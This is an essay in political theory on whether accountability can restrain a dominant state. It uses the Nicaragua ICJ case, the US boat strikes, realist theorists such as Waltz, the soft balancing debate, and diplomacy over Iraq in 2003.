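# Whether accountability can bind a state that faces no countervailing power

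## What it means to hold a powerful state to account

States regularly harm people beyond their borders, who have no vote in those states. Political theorists and international lawyers have long asked whether these outsiders can still hold a state to account. The question is hardest when the state is dominant, meaning that it has far more military, economic or technological power than any other, because there may be nobody who can make it stop or pay compensation.

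In the 1980s, the United States backed the Contra rebels against Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. According to the Court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the United States announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. The judges continued without it. In June 1986 they found that the United States had breached customary international law by using force against Nicaragua and intervening in its affairs. They told the United States to stop at once and make reparation, and left the amount for later.

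The United States never paid Nicaragua reparations. It vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution calling for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. Nicaragua filed its pleading on reparation in 1988. Two years later the court's registrar wrote to both governments about a hearing date, and Washington did not reply, according to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1991), the order that closed the case. By the time of that order, the Nicaraguan government of the time had renounced all further right of action. President Daniel Ortega was still demanding payment in 2023, in a letter that appears in ScheerPost's *US Legally Owes Nicaragua Reparations* (2023).

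A more recent case has gone much the same way so far. Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The strikes had killed at least 248 people by early December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). In *United States*, UN human rights experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026) called the killings "extrajudicial and unlawful" and said that the families had a right to full reparation. The US government defends the campaign as lawful, according to Dominican Republic Post's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026).

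The families of two Trinidadian men killed in a U.S. boat strike sued in an American federal court in January 2026. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, without addressing whether the killings were lawful, according to Beecher Local's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* (2026). Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* argues that the first obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. So the families may get a hearing only if the law of the state they are suing allows it.

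### The parts of accountability

Both cases had some of the parts of accountability. Much of what follows relies on the account of those parts in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by the political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane (2005). They define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Judging requires information, and people must generally recognize that the standards are legitimate and that the judge has the authority to apply them. A sanction here is any penalty that someone imposes for breaching a standard, including loss of office, money or cooperation as well as trade embargoes. The account-holder is whoever has the right to call the power to account.

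Nicaragua had standards to appeal to, in customary law and in a 1956 treaty with the United States. It presented information to the court through five witnesses, and it got a judgment. But it had no sanction to enforce that judgment, and the United States did not accept that the court had jurisdiction.

That last gap raises a difficulty for the definition. If accountability requires the powerful state itself to recognize its judge, the state can escape by refusing. Grant and Keohane require only "general recognition", which can exist even if one state refuses, but they do not say how much dissent it allows. Keohane's earlier article, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), requires only that an actor claim a right to influence another and actually have some influence. By that looser definition, nearly every organization is accountable to some extent,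 and the interesting question becomes how much, and to whom.

It seems right to treat accountability as a matter of degree, but it has a minimum. An account-holder need not get all the information it wants, and its sanctions need not change anyone's behaviour, but it must be able to impose some penalty. Keohane's example of a relationship that fails this test is Stalin and the Supreme Soviet. Stalin was formally the assembly's agent, but a member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed. Authorizing a ruler does not make him accountable either. In Thomas Hobbes's political theory, the sovereign acts with his subjects' authority but owes them no account.

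Accountability also differs by who the account-holder is. Internal accountability is to those who delegated the power. An American president, for example, answers to voters, Congress and the courts. External accountability is to those whom the power affects, such as Nicaraguan villagers or a fisherman's family in Trinidad. Keohane (2006) argues in *Accountability in World Politics* that the external kind matters most morally, and admits that he has no satisfactory remedy for its failures. The two can also conflict, because a government that is very responsive to its own citizens may for that reason serve them at the expense of foreigners.

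### Accountability and other restraints

Many things restrain states without holding them to account, most obviously coercion by rivals. In the old European balance of power, states restrained each other by threatening war, and Grant and Keohane deny that this was accountability "in any meaningful sense".

A state can be constrained, in the sense that something makes it act differently from how it would like to, without being held to account. Suppose a strong state wants to seize a port from a weak neighbour, but stays at home because a rival power threatens war. The neighbour is safe, but the rival acted to keep the port out of its competitor's hands, and it might have made the same threat if the strong state had been sending troops to stop a massacre. No standard was at stake between the two powers, and neither owed the other an explanation. If the strong state buys the rival off with territory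 elsewhere, the threat disappears and the neighbour has no ground for complaint against the rival.

Checks and balances differ from accountability in their timing. A check stops an act beforehand by requiring the agreement of another body with its own interests. Accountability comes afterwards, when someone exposes the act, judges it and penalizes it. Grant and Keohane illustrate this with the US Constitution, where the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. The American veto in the Security Council was also a check, and in that case it blocked accountability.

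The remaining restraint is bargaining, in which states must give something up to get what they need from one another. Governments that negotiated tariffs in the nineteenth century were limited in what they could achieve, but they had no prior obligations to each other on tariffs, so they could not hold one another to account.

Keohane considers the objection that all this is word-splitting and that only coercion and economic pressure have ever limited abuse in world politics. He grants that "there is something in" it, but answers that accountability, where states can set it up, restrains power more regularly and at far lower cost than force does. That is a good reason to want accountability, but it does not show that accountability can exist without coercive power. Grant and Keohane say that those who would hold the powerful to account "need power themselves". Deterring a state is different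 from penalizing it, but rivals and account-holders may well rely on the same power to do so. If so, a state that no rival can deter will also tend to escape penalties from account-holders.

### Three senses of "bind"

Much of the disagreement about whether accountability can bind a dominant state arises because people use "bind" in at least three ways.

- **Obligation.** A rule binds a state if the state has a duty to follow it, whatever the state then does.
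- **Influence.** A rule binds a state if having the duty changes the state's conduct.
- **Enforcement.** A rule binds a state if somebody can make it comply, or make it pay for not complying.

A state can have a legal obligation that neither influences its conduct nor can be enforced. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment obliged the United States to pay Nicaragua, but Nicaragua never received the money and had no way to collect it. Influence can also occur without enforcement, as when a state repays a debt that no creditor could collect. When a state breaks a rule, takes the penalty and carries on, the rule has been enforced without influencing the state's conduct.

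International lawyers usually use "accountability" to mean obligation, as do the UN experts who insist that those responsible for the boat strikes must answer for them. Realists, such as Kenneth Waltz, who argued that only opposing power restrains the strong, can accept that the obligation exists but deny that it has much influence on a state unless someone can enforce it. Theorists of accountability include enforcement in the concept itself, so they don't consider a dominant state accountable if nobody could penalize it, even when it behaves well.

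The three replies to the realists make different claims. Those who rely on internalized norms, standards that a state follows because its people think them right or take them for granted, claim that norms can influence a state without enforcement. Those who rely on domestic institutions claim that enforcement comes from inside the state. The appeal to long-run self-interest is harder to classify because, although it implies that the state's conduct will change, it is unclear whether the state would be acting out of duty or merely out of prudence.

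Evidence that a dominant state kept an inconvenient promise therefore counts against the realist but not against the accountability theorist, who does not claim that unaccountable states always behave badly. For the people a state harms, influence is probably the sense of accountability that matters most, since they want the harm to stop. But they also have reason to care about enforcement, because without it their safety depends on the state continuing to choose restraint.

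### When a penalty deters

Accountability works after the fact, yet it can prevent abuses, because a state that expects a penalty may decide that the act is not worth it. The simplest way to put this is a condition familiar from the economics of crime. Let *G* be what the state gains from an act, *S* the cost to it of the penalty, and *p* the probability that someone imposes the penalty. The prospect of the penalty restrains the state only if

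*pS* > *G*.

Suppose a state would gain $10 billion by seizing a disputed gas field. Other countries have threatened trade restrictions that would cost it $40 billion, and its leaders see a 30 percent chance that those countries will follow through. The expected penalty is $12 billion, which is more than the gain, so the state holds back. The break-even point is 25 percent, so if the leaders lower their estimate to 20 percent, the expected penalty drops to $8 billion and the state goes ahead.

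If the other countries become so dependent on the state, or so afraid of it, that none of them would dare to act, then *p* is zero and threatening a $400 billion loss would have no effect. If the state stops needing their trade, its loss from the restrictions, *S*, might fall to $5 billion. Even a certain penalty of that size would not deter it, and if *S* reached zero the restrictions would be purely symbolic.

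Dominance tends to lower both *p* and *S*. Imposing a sanction usually harms the account-holder too, as Keohane points out, and the harm is greater when the target can retaliate, so *p* falls. A large and rich state does not rely on other countries' money or depend much on any one market, so *S* falls too. When either reaches zero, the state refrains only from acts it has no wish to commit, those for which *G* is zero or less. Any other restraint would have to come from norms that make the act worth less to the state, domestic penalties that restore *p* and *S*, or future losses that follow from the act without anyone imposing them.

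The condition is crude because it treats the state as a single decision-maker that cares only about average outcomes, when leaders may pocket the gain and leave the public to bear the penalty. It also leaves out the chance, *q*, that the state will suffer the penalty even if it behaves. Only the added risk from misbehaving deters the state, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* > *G*. If the other countries in the example were 30 percent likely to restrict trade whatever happened to the gas field, their threat would do nothing to protect it. Accountability therefore has one practical advantage over plain hostility, since a penalty that depends on a judgment about conduct gives the state a reason to behave, while a hostile rival may strike in any case.

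### Degrees of dominance

A state faces no countervailing power at all if other actors cannot block or punish it even when they act together. No state has reached this limiting case, though some have come closer than others.

| What others can still do | Example |
|---|---|
| Individual rivals can block the state by force | European great powers in a working balance of power |
| Only a coalition can block it by force | Napoleonic France |
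| Others cannot block it, but can withhold things it wants | The United States in trade disputes |
| Others can do little beyond damaging its reputation | The United States over Iraq in 2003 |
| Others can do nothing that matters to it | None so far |

The United States appears twice because dominance varies with the issue. On trade, it accepted World Trade Organization (WTO) tribunals, which Grant and Keohane describe as the major exception to the rule that powerful states do not submit to outside supervision. That exception has since weakened, because American refusals to approve new judges left the WTO's appeals body unable to hear cases in 2019. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the invasion of Iraq, but it went ahead. Grant and Keohane judge that the United States was then "largely immune from sanctions", partly because of its material resources and partly because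 its public did not react badly to criticism from abroad.

Even so, the immunity had limits. Keohane observes that the American government spent the following years trying to repair its reputation, for instance by accepting that the International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction over crimes in Sudan. This is fairly weak evidence of restraint, since such concessions gave up little and came after the invasion, but a state with nothing to fear from others' opinion would not have made them. The response to the boat strikes also suggests limits. Saul and colleagues asked other governments to stop sharing intelligence and military assets with the United States, a request that would have little point unless Washington had some use for them.

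A dominant state needs people's labour, expertise, purchases and willingness to fight, and these are most of what outsiders can withhold from it. A state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to replace much of this with machines and overpower its remaining rivals, so the case in the bottom row of the table has become a practical question.

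## The realist view that only opposing power restrains a dominant state

The best-known early statement of the realist view comes from a negotiation on the Aegean island of Melos in 416 BC. Athens was fighting a long war against Sparta, and its navy controlled most of the islands. Melos, a Spartan colony, had refused to submit. Thucydides reports in *The Peloponnesian War* that the Athenians landed with 38 ships and some 3,400 soldiers, and sent envoys to offer the Melians a choice between paying tribute and war before attacking.

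The envoys declined to discuss justice. They would not pretend that Athens had earned its empire by defeating Persia, or that Melos had wronged them, and they asked the Melians to drop such arguments too. Justice, they said, matters only when both sides are about equally strong. Otherwise, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They added that men rule wherever they can by a law of their nature, and that anyone with Athens's power, including the Melians, would do the same.

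The Melians complained that the Athenians had come as judges in their own cause. Since the envoys would not hear about justice, the Melians argued from Athenian interests. They said that Athens might fall one day and would then want the custom that lets people in danger appeal to fairness. They warned that if Athens attacked a neutral, every other neutral would expect to be next and would become an enemy, and that Sparta would surely help its own colonists. The Athenians replied that mainland neutrals did not worry them, that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled, and that they accepted the risk of their own fall. The Melians surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island.

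Other people's power influenced Athens even here. The envoys explained that they could not accept Melos as a friendly neutral because their subjects would see this as weakness and might revolt. In this case, fear of revolt made Athens harsher. Athens lost the war twelve years later, too late to help the Melians.

Thucydides composed the speeches at least partly himself, and one massacre cannot show that the strong always do what they can. To offer more than a grim observation, realists need to explain why unopposed power should lead to abuse no matter who holds it.

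### Waltz on unbalanced power

Kenneth Waltz's structural realism starts from the fact that states have no authority above them, and explains much of their behaviour by how power is distributed among them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he applied the theory to the United States, which the collapse of the Soviet Union had left without an equal.

Waltz begins by arguing that threats discipline a state, and that "absence of threat permits policy to become capricious". For over forty years the Soviet threat kept American policy fairly constant, and allies could count on American protection because it seemed to make America safer too. Once the threat had gone, the United States could act or not as it liked.

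If outside pressure no longer shapes a state's policy, something inside the country will, whether an election, a lobby, an ideal or ambition. Waltz doesn't claim that these impulses are always bad, and he accepts that many American leaders sincerely wanted to spread democracy. But he thinks good intentions offer little protection, because the powerful state decides for itself what counts as peace, justice and well-being, and other countries may disagree. As in the Melian complaint, a government that sinks boats because it has decided they carry drugs is a judge in its own cause, however sincere it is.

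Waltz concludes that even if the dominant state behaves well, weaker states cannot rely on it, because its power will remain when the mood or the government changes. A small country might get on well with one American president and have no protection against the next.

Waltz notes that America's founders warned against power without checks and balances, and asks why unbalanced power should be any less dangerous between states than within one. A weak state beside a dominant one is rather like a citizen under a president with no Congress and no courts. The founders did not need to assume that every president would be a tyrant, only that some might be and that nobody could tell in advance which.

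The analogy with the American constitution works better for the danger of unchecked power than for the remedy. The framers gave each branch the means to resist the others, but nobody designed the distribution of power among states, and if one state outgrows the rest, no constitution gives the others a veto. Waltz has to rely on other states restoring the balance for their own safety.

### What Waltz's cases can show

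Waltz spends longest on NATO, the alliance the United States and its European partners had formed against the Soviet Union. He had expected it to fade after the Cold War, but it took in new members. He attributes the expansion to American politics and ambition. President Bill Clinton promoted it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent. Arms manufacturers lobbied for the new market, and the United States wanted to keep its hold over European defence policy. Russia objected to the expansion but could not stop it.

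This is decent evidence that a state without rivals can follow its domestic politics abroad. It is much weaker evidence that such a state abuses its power, since the Polish and Czech leaders were pressing to join. It is also awkward for Waltz, who had predicted the opposite and blames his mistake on "an underestimation of America's folly". That amounts to admitting that his theory could not predict what America would do.

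The United States failed to respond to the genocidal war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. Even then, Waltz says, it acted to preserve its leadership in Europe and not for its own security. He thinks this one example is enough to show that a dominant power acts abroad "only when the spirit moves it". The example shows that American policy was erratic, but the failing was neglect. A rival superpower would hardly have corrected that, and the pressure that ended it came from a domestic opponent of the president.

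Central America is a better test, because the United States has dominated the region for more than a century. Waltz finds little evidence of self-restraint there, and describes the mining of Nicaragua's waters and the 1989 invasion of Panama as blatant violations of international law. The record is more mixed than he suggests. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American states tried between 1898 and 1936 to end American interventions by creating norms against them. They used law, international organizations, diplomacy and public rhetoric, but never an open military alliance. By 1934 American marines had left Nicaragua and Haiti, and in 1936 Washington signed a protocol against intervention. The Depression had also made occupations harder to afford, so the norms don't fully explain the change. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954,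 but before that the United States had shown comparative restraint for about two decades in a region where no one could have forced it to.

Waltz's other case is monetary. Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price. President Richard Nixon ended that in August 1971 because, on Waltz's account, the system no longer served American interests. This is a clear example of a strong state dropping a promise that others relied on, but it is less clear that it did so for lack of opposition. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) recall in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that France had been buying large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the system, while Germany and Japan resisted changes in the value of their currencies. Nixon acted partly because foreign governments held more dollars than the United States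 had gold to redeem, which gave them leverage that contributed to his decision.

The timing is also a problem for the realist view, since Nixon's decision and the mining of Nicaragua's waters both came while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. If opposing power restrains a dominant state, a rival with thousands of nuclear weapons should have made some difference. Waltz could answer that Moscow had little power to spare for Central America. That seems right, but it narrows his claim, because a balance between the great powers would then protect a weak state only if one of them were able and willing to act where the abuse is happening.

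### The coalition that did not form

Waltz expected the imbalance to correct itself. Weaker states can balance against a much stronger one by building up their own forces or forming alliances, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He thought the United States would also weaken itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. His candidates for restoring the balance were China, Japan, the European Union or a German-led coalition, and, in the more distant future, Russia. He wrote that the balance would return "in the blink of an eye" in historical perspective, though he admitted that he could not predict from theory when it would happen.

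Other states could restrain a dominant state by balancing against it, or balancing could be likely enough that the state behaves well to prevent it. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, call this second possibility the strongest realist argument for restraint over the years. But the argument works only if good behaviour makes a hostile coalition less likely. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *p*, the probability of such a coalition if the state abuses its power, must exceed *q*, the probability if it does not. If other states balance against power regardless of how it is used, *p* equals *q* and the state gains nothing by restraint.

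Waltz comes close to this position, although he allows that the United States could hasten the new balance by antagonizing Russia and China. Another realist, Stephen Walt, argues that states respond to threats, which they judge by intentions as well as capabilities. If he is right, *q* is lower than *p* and a dominant state has a reason to be careful. The hope that fear of a coalition will restrain a dominant state therefore depends more on Walt's theory than on Waltz's.

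The realist view also depends on a coalition being possible, an assumption William Wohlforth challenged. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that a system with a single great power was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. He and Stephen Brooks later explained why the usual expectation of balancing does not fit the American case.

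Distance is part of the explanation. The great coalitions of the past formed against land powers in the middle of Europe, whose armies threatened to invade their neighbours. The United States is an ocean away from the other major powers, which have more reason to worry about each other because they are closer together.

The gap in capabilities also matters. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that earlier leading states were ahead militarily or economically, but never both. The United States was ahead in both, and in 2004 it spent less than 4 percent of its national income on defence, compared with 5 to 14 percent during the Cold War. It could have spent far more if challenged, and its opponents would have had to coordinate several governments.

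Their most original point is that American dominance already existed. Between the seventeenth century and 1991, states had balanced only against powers that were still rising. Nobody had developed a theory of how to bring down a state that was already dominant, and many governments now benefited enough from the existing order that they were reluctant to make sacrifices to overturn it.

A made-up example shows why these obstacles reinforce one another. Suppose five states could restrain a dominant one together. Joining costs each state $10 billion, and each contribution gives every one of the five $4 billion worth of safety. If everyone joins, each state gets $20 billion of safety for $10 billion. But each state gets back only $4 billion from its own $10 billion, so it does better to let the others pay, and if all five reason this way, nobody joins.

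A state bordering Napoleon's France might have valued its own contribution to opposing him at $15 billion, because without it the French army would soon arrive. It would have joined regardless of what other states did. A distant state lacks that motive. A large gap in power further discourages states from contributing, since one or two contributions may achieve nothing and the dominant state can punish whoever moves first.

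Waltz wrote that weak and divided states may find it impossible to combine against a much stronger one despite "ample provocation", and that this had long been the condition of the Western Hemisphere. He also thought that the United States had suppressed balancing in Europe. He treated these as limits on a general tendency to balance, but they look more like a systematic pattern. As one state's advantage grows, the others have more need of the counterweight that realists prescribe but find it harder to build.

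That is a serious objection to the prediction that opposing power will emerge, but it does not refute the claim that only opposing power restrains a dominant state. If that claim is right and no opposing power is coming, nothing will restrain the dominant state. Brooks and Wohlforth favour American restraint, but they think the case for it has to rest on America's long-term interest because they see no coalition that would compel it.

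China's rise has reopened the argument. Brooks, in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), concedes that American power is less overwhelming than it was, but maintains that other countries still cannot match it by forming alliances or building up arms. A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, replies that whether states balance is more informative than how intensely they do so, and that American behaviour already reflects growing constraints. Layne had argued earlier, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), that states may be balancing well before they change the distribution of power.

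Both points are fair, and Waltz may yet be right about the direction of change. But a prediction with no date is hard to test. It also does little for people whom a dominant state is harming now, who cannot wait a generation for a rival that may take no interest in them.

### Soft balancing and its test

Some realists answered that balancing had begun in a milder form. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military strength. He warned that this soft balancing could lay the basis for military balancing if Washington kept up its aggressive unilateral policies. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, similarly held that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly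 given up on counter-alliances and arms build-ups but still had other ways to resist American power.

If the proponents of soft balancing were right, states would have a usable way to restrain a dominant power without going to war or submitting to it. But governments often obstruct each other for many reasons, so Brooks and Wohlforth proposed a test. An action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, and only if it plausibly makes that state safer from American power. They compared this explanation with four others: economic interest, security problems in the state's own region, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics.

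They gave little weight to speeches, because a president gives up nothing by talking of a "multipolar world" and often wins votes by doing so. They asked instead whether the policy shifted power or imposed constraints, and what the state was willing to give up for it. Then they applied the test to the four cases that believers in soft balancing cited most.

Russia sold weapons to China and India mainly because its arms industry needed customers. The industry was producing less than a third of what it had in 1992, and in 2001 only a tenth of Russian defence firms received orders from the state. Brooks and Wohlforth judge that Moscow would have been just as eager to export if the United States had cut its defence spending by two-thirds. Because the sales strengthened other armies, these partnerships looked like the most promising check on American power, but the treaties contained no promise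 of mutual defence, and none of the three countries had accepted a major cost in its relations with Washington for the partnerships. Brooks and Wohlforth grant that China wanted the weapons partly because of American support for Taiwan, though that dispute dated from 1949.

Russia was also helping Iran build a nuclear reactor at Bushehr, against American objections. The contract was worth up to $1 billion to an industry with almost no customers at home, and Russia wanted Iranian cooperation over the Caspian Sea. When evidence of Iran's weapons-related work emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were using Iran as a counterweight.

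The European Union was meanwhile planning a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops. European officials wanted it mostly because they feared that the Americans would not intervene in the next Balkan crisis. The force would have complemented the American military, and it took money from the advanced weapons that Europe would have needed to compete with the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly to domestic politics and disagreement about the war itself, although they accept in their article on unilateralism that American disregard for the Security Council may have contributed.

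Their evidence ends in 2005, before Russia and China grew much more hostile to the United States, and their standard of proof is hard to meet because motives are usually mixed and the relevant governments are secretive. But the argument for soft balancing held up poorly in the cases its supporters had chosen.

The dispute between the two camps obscures why the motive for opposition matters to accountability. A state that objects to a particular policy comes closer to holding the United States to account than one that resists American power as such, because its opposition depends on what Washington does. So if most opposition comes from disagreements over policy, that counts against balance-of-power theory but is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to hold a dominant state to account. The small size of the penalties is less encouraging. In most of these cases governments took care not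 to damage their relations with Washington, and a deliberately mild penalty is unlikely to outweigh more than a small gain.

### War with a single great power

Wohlforth claims that a unipolar world is peaceful because the dominant state has no rival to fight and can settle quarrels among the others. This might seem to soften the realist view. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that this leaves out the wars a dominant state fights against weak states.

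When there are several great powers, a weak state threatened by one of them can look to another for support, and fear of a wider war makes everyone more cautious. When there is only one great power, weak states have no such sponsor. Those with nuclear weapons can still deter an attack, but the rest have to guess what the dominant state intends, and some will try to arm themselves. The dominant state sees this as a challenge and may attack before they succeed. On Monteiro's account, that can happen even if it only wants to keep things as they are. If it wants to change them in its favour, it will also fight weak states. If it withdraws from the world, other states are more likely to fight among themselves.

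Monteiro compares the periods before and after 1990 by counting "great power years", so that one year with two great powers counts as two.

| Period | Share of great power years at war | Wars begun per great power year |
|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two great powers, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3.4% |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 59% | 18.2% |

The last row describes only one country over 22 years. The United States was at war in 13 of them, and 11 of those were years of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without these two wars the figure would be 9 percent. Monteiro himself says the period is too short for a proper test. Even so, the numbers show that peace among the strongest states can coexist with frequent war against weaker states, which most need protection.

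His theory has a limit that bears on the case of a state nobody can resist. He says his argument would no longer apply if the dominant state could control how every other state behaved abroad, because the system would then be a hierarchy. Such a world might be perfectly peaceful, but weaker states can get peace by submitting, as Melos could have.

### Restraint from within

Waltz's theory gives grounds for objecting to the claim that only opposing power restrains a dominant state. "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states," he writes. He adds that a state stronger than any other can decide for itself whether to yield to those pressures, with little to fear in the short run. But if outside pressures barely affect a dominant state, its conduct must depend mostly on what happens inside it, and structural realism has no theory of that. Waltz says that "internal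 impulses prevail", and his argument does not rule out that those impulses include scruples, a constitution that officials respect, or reluctance to spend money on foreign wars.

Monteiro's description of American strategy partly supports this. He says the United States mostly defended the existing order from 1990 to 2001. It then tried to change the Middle East by force until about 2005, while still defending the existing order in Europe and East Asia and staying largely disengaged from Africa. It was the only great power throughout. Since the distribution of power changed little, it cannot explain the shift in strategy, though the September 11 attacks were an external event.

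Waltz even gives an example of a victor that held back. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, its chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded the king not to march on Vienna, and Prussia took no Austrian territory. Thirteen years later Austria-Hungary became Germany's ally. Prussia was not an unrivalled power, since it still had to worry about France, but Bismarck showed more restraint than the defeated Austrians could have forced on him.

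A realist can fall back on a more careful claim, that opposing power is the only restraint on which weaker states can rely, because it works whoever is in office. Waltz says something like this about democracies when he warns that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace". This is much more plausible than the claim that only opposing power ever restrains a dominant state. But whether it is true depends on how long domestic restraints last and how easily a government can remove them, and we cannot learn either from the distribution of power among states. In 1993 Waltz hoped that America's preoccupation with its own problems would make it more forbearing abroad, but added that he "would not bet on it". His doubt may well have been wise, but it was a judgement about American politics, on which his theory gave him no special authority.

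## The view that accountability needs someone able to impose a penalty

Weak states that cannot count on a rival army to protect them may still hope for some help from courts, lenders, allies and public opinion. Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms for holding states, companies, charities and international bodies to account, none of which relies on force. But each works only for those who already have some power, such as money, a seat on a board or cooperation that the other side needs. Small, poor countries mostly lack such power, and their citizens have even less of it.

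### Seven mechanisms and who could use them

Hierarchical accountability is the control that a superior has over a subordinate. The UN Secretary-General has this control over UN staff, but a state has no superior.

In supervisory accountability, one organization supervises another. Governments supervise the World Bank through its executive board, and the International Monetary Fund supervises governments that borrow from it. States usually accept close supervision only when they are in serious difficulty. A dominant state is rarely in that position and is more likely to be one of the supervisors. Keohane notes, for example, that Boutros Boutros-Ghali did not get a second term as UN Secretary-General because the United States had a low opinion of him.

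WTO tribunals have judged American trade policy, but a country that wins a case has to enforce the ruling itself. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 a WTO arbitrator set the retaliation it could seek at $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. Antigua could have retaliated by letting its people copy American films and software, but it had to weigh that against its need for American tourists and goodwill.

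Fiscal accountability lets those who fund an institution hold it to account by withholding money. It helped the English Parliament gain power over the king in the seventeenth century. A dominant state raises its own taxes, so no foreign body can cut off its budget. But it can withhold money from others, as the United States did with part of its UN dues from the mid-1980s.

Legal accountability needs a court that can reach the defendant. Nicaragua's experience at the International Court of Justice was discouraging, and the International Criminal Court has fared worse against the United States, which never joined it. In 2002 Congress authorized the president to use all necessary means to free any American the court detained, and in 2025 the US government imposed economic sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

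Market accountability comes from investors and consumers who take their money elsewhere. Grant and Keohane's claim that large and powerful states do not depend on markets seems too strong. In April 2025 investors sold American government bonds after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and within about a week he had paused most of them. The American government borrows so much that it has reason to care what lenders think. But the investors were mainly protecting their savings, and they might have reacted the same way to a very expensive programme of famine relief. Their leverage is also of little use to people who own no bonds, such as a fisherman's family in Trinidad.

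In peer accountability, organizations judge their counterparts and cooperate less with those that behave badly. In 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats with the United States because it thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. This was almost exactly the kind of peer sanction Grant and Keohane describe, because Britain judged the strikes against a legal standard and penalized the United States for them, but the strikes continued.

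Finally, reputational accountability works through public opinion. Keohane's example is the US Supreme Court. Its judges serve for life and nobody can cut their pay, but they have to justify their decisions in writing, and a devastating critique of an opinion can be a real punishment because they care what other lawyers think of them. Nike had reason to worry when activists criticized the conditions in its suppliers' factories in the 1990s because its customers could buy other shoes. A bad reputation hurts those who want their critics' respect or need something the critics can withhold. A dominant state may need very little from its critics, and its leaders may not want their respect.

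Grant and Keohane conclude that only peer and reputational accountability consistently apply to very powerful states from outside, and that even these depend on some agreement about what is legitimate. More formal mechanisms tend to make others answer to the powerful. Andonova (2025) argues in *The scope of accountability of international organisations* that these organizations are most accountable to members with the political and financial power to impose consequences. The history of the word "accountability" fits this pattern. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, repeats an account that traces it to 1085, when William I, the most powerful man in England after conquering it, ordered its landholders to render a count of what they possessed.

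MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, describes arrangements in which proxies, often campaigning organizations, demand answers on behalf of people who lack the power to do so themselves. Campaigners have won complaints procedures at the World Bank this way, but the Bank depends on governments that campaigners can lobby. Against a dominant state, a proxy needs leverage over the state itself or over its voters.

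In *Accountability and Contracting Out by Global Administrative Bodies*, Ferejohn (2006) goes further than Grant and Keohane by counting physical force among the sanctions that can make someone politically accountable. If he is right, a rival's army can hold a state to account, and the accountability theorist agrees with the realist. Grant and Keohane's narrower definition avoids this conclusion but leaves outsiders with fewer ways to hold a dominant state to account.

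### Iraq in 2003

Grant and Keohane illustrate the weakness of peer and reputational accountability with the diplomacy before the invasion of Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to comply with its disarmament obligations and warned of serious consequences if it did not. The American and British governments were soon preparing for war, while France, Germany and Russia wanted to give the weapons inspectors more time. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented satellite photographs and intercepted conversations to the Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

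France, Germany and Russia were not persuaded, and on March 5 their foreign ministers declared that they would not allow a resolution authorizing force to pass. The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed one but abandoned it on March 17 without a vote. The invasion began three days later.

The opponents succeeded in withholding the Council's approval, and much of the world considered the war illegitimate. Grant and Keohane give several reasons why this did not stop the war.

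Governments did not agree on what makes a war legitimate. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia over its treatment of Kosovo without the UN Security Council's authorization, and an independent commission later judged that war illegal but legitimate. France and Germany had both taken part, which made it awkward for them to argue in 2003 that no war could be legitimate without a Council vote, although they could still argue that invading Iraq was a mistake.

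The United States also had the means to fight without its critics' help. The refusal that most hampered its invasion plans came from Turkey, whose parliament voted on March 1 not to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, despite an offer of billions of dollars in aid. The American army had to give up its planned northern front, but it could still attack from Kuwait.

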